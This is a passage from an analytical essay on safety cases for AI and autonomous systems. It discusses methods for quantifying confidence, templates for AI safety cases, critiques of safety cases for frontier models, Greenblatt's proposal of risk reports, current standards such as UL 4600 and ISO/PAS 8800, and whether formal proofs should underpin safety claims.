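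Graydon and Holloway (2016) made a broader criticism in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve methods for NASA and found that nine gave implausible results in some examples. One of the nine used the same model of belief, disbelief and uncertainty as Herd and Burton. The inventors had usually supported their methods with a single worked example that gave a sensible result, and Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy results in practice.

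One of their examples is especially relevant to open environments. In a small safety argument, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor using that method could be almost certain that hazards were missing and still report high confidence that the system was safe.

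Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should check the logic first. Someone who gave the hazard list a 0.01% chance of being complete would have to reject the argument before calculating a confidence figure. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so the result would be 0.009% even if someone did the calculation. This deals with the example, but if the engineers wrongly put 99.9% on their hazard list, the method gives 89.9%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

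Their own record is also a reason for some caution. In 2024 they proposed multiplying together the confidence in every item at the bottom of the tree. With 20 items at 99% each, this gives 82%. Deleting one item raises the result to 83%, so a case appears stronger with less evidence. They pointed this out themselves and said engineers would have to reassess the weakened argument. They have since stopped recommending the method for general use. Their newer method takes account of why a claim has several parts, for example whether the parts cover different situations or check the same one in different ways.

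Verbal estimates of likelihood can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "a fair chance" of success in different ways. In the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. A confidence figure is probably best used to compare parts of one argument and find the weak ones. It should not be the only basis for deciding whether the system may run.

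### When the AI has no stated domain

A general-purpose chatbot has no route, speed limit or timetable, so it lacks the stated domain that Khlaaf wanted risk assessments to start from. The company that trained the model usually can't define such a domain, but a company that uses the model in a tool for summarising hospital letters can.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why older safety cases fit AI poorly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. A supplier may also update the underlying model without telling the firms that built products on it, leaving them with evidence about an earlier version of their system.

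Lee and colleagues published reusable templates for developers in January 2026. The templates distinguish claims that assert something about a system, set limits on it or describe its abilities. They also include patterns for common difficulties, such as updating a model that is already in service. Where there is no right answer, a developer can argue that the AI is no worse than the existing process. The case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which would naturally be compared with human evaluators. If those officials favour large firms, an AI that agrees with them will share their bias and still pass the comparison. Lee and colleagues accept that such comparisons give weaker support than a deductive argument.

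In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier model couldn't give serious help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence. This is unsurprising, because the argument depends on how well the testers brought out the model's abilities, and there is no long record of similar tests.

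In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at York, make the more basic criticism that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In their view, the typical safety case for releasing a frontier model is that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to begin before training and continue until the model is withdrawn. They also found a published template that supported the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with test evidence but no argument connecting the two.

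They sketch an alternative for two hazards: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. For each, the argument covers decisions during development, controls at release and monitoring afterwards. This is a clear improvement on testing alone, because a developer can sometimes remove a hazard more reliably by changing the training data than by adding a filter later. But the sketch's top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and covering two hazards can't support a claim that broad. A real safety case would need a much longer list of hazards and a reason to think that list was sufficient.

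### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to using safety cases for frontier AI at all. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A developer following this advice could publish a risk report, which estimates the size of the risk and sets out the evidence in both directions. The developer would then be free to conclude that the system isn't acceptably safe, whereas a developer writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that it is and looks for support.

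Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case also involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a bad one is just "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. Defeaters help prevent this, especially if outsiders write them. Others have proposed that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

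Greenblatt's objection is strongest when developers can't honestly show that a model's risk is low, because they can still write a truthful risk report but not a truthful safety case. However, a failed safety case is a clear reason to stop, whereas a company can report a 5% chance of disaster and release the model anyway. Risk reports therefore need a rule about how much risk is acceptable and someone with the power to enforce it.

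### What current rules ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that in aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type. For modern airliners, this means about one such failure per billion flight hours.

The rules for AI are less settled. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) report that standards and regulations are arriving so quickly that developers of automated vehicles need guidance on which ones to apply. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI components are safe enough. The UN's approach to automated driving combines the manufacturer's safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls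 for companies with the most capable models to assess severe risks and explain why they consider them acceptable. According to Feakins and colleagues, carmakers can derive detailed safety requirements from ISO 26262, but developers of frontier AI have no established standards they could use in this way.

### Foundation or tool?

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want the entire safety case to rest on a proof about the world model. There is a good argument for this, since a shared causal model can reveal dangerous combinations such as freezing fog, and a proof can cover plans that nobody tested.

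In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a proof is one piece of evidence among many. Engineers do the calculation outside the assurance case, then add the result to it with reasons to trust the method and the tools. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". Lee and colleagues likewise list causal explanation as one of five kinds of argument, alongside comparisons and risk estimates. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long struggled to apply them even to more modest software.

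The two views have different consequences when the model turns out to be wrong. Suppose the operator rested its whole case on the proof of 2.8 collisions per 10,000 trips. When the fog freezes on the road, the proof no longer applies, and the operator has no other evidence of how dangerous the shuttle now is. Suppose instead that the engineers had used the same model to look for hazards and decide what to monitor, and had supported the case with separate claims. They would lose the 2.8 figure, but the governor would still limit the motor, the brake tests on ice would still be valid, and the injury records would still be accurate for the trips they cover. The engineers could use those claims to choose a lower speed that afternoon.

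In an open environment, there is strong reason to treat the causal model as a tool rather than as the foundation of a safety claim. It can reasonably be the foundation where engineers control the conditions, as in a sealed machine or a program with a fixed set of inputs. A self-driving shuttle on a public road involves both kinds of conditions, so its engineers could rely on a proof for the brake controller but not for the claim about pedestrians.
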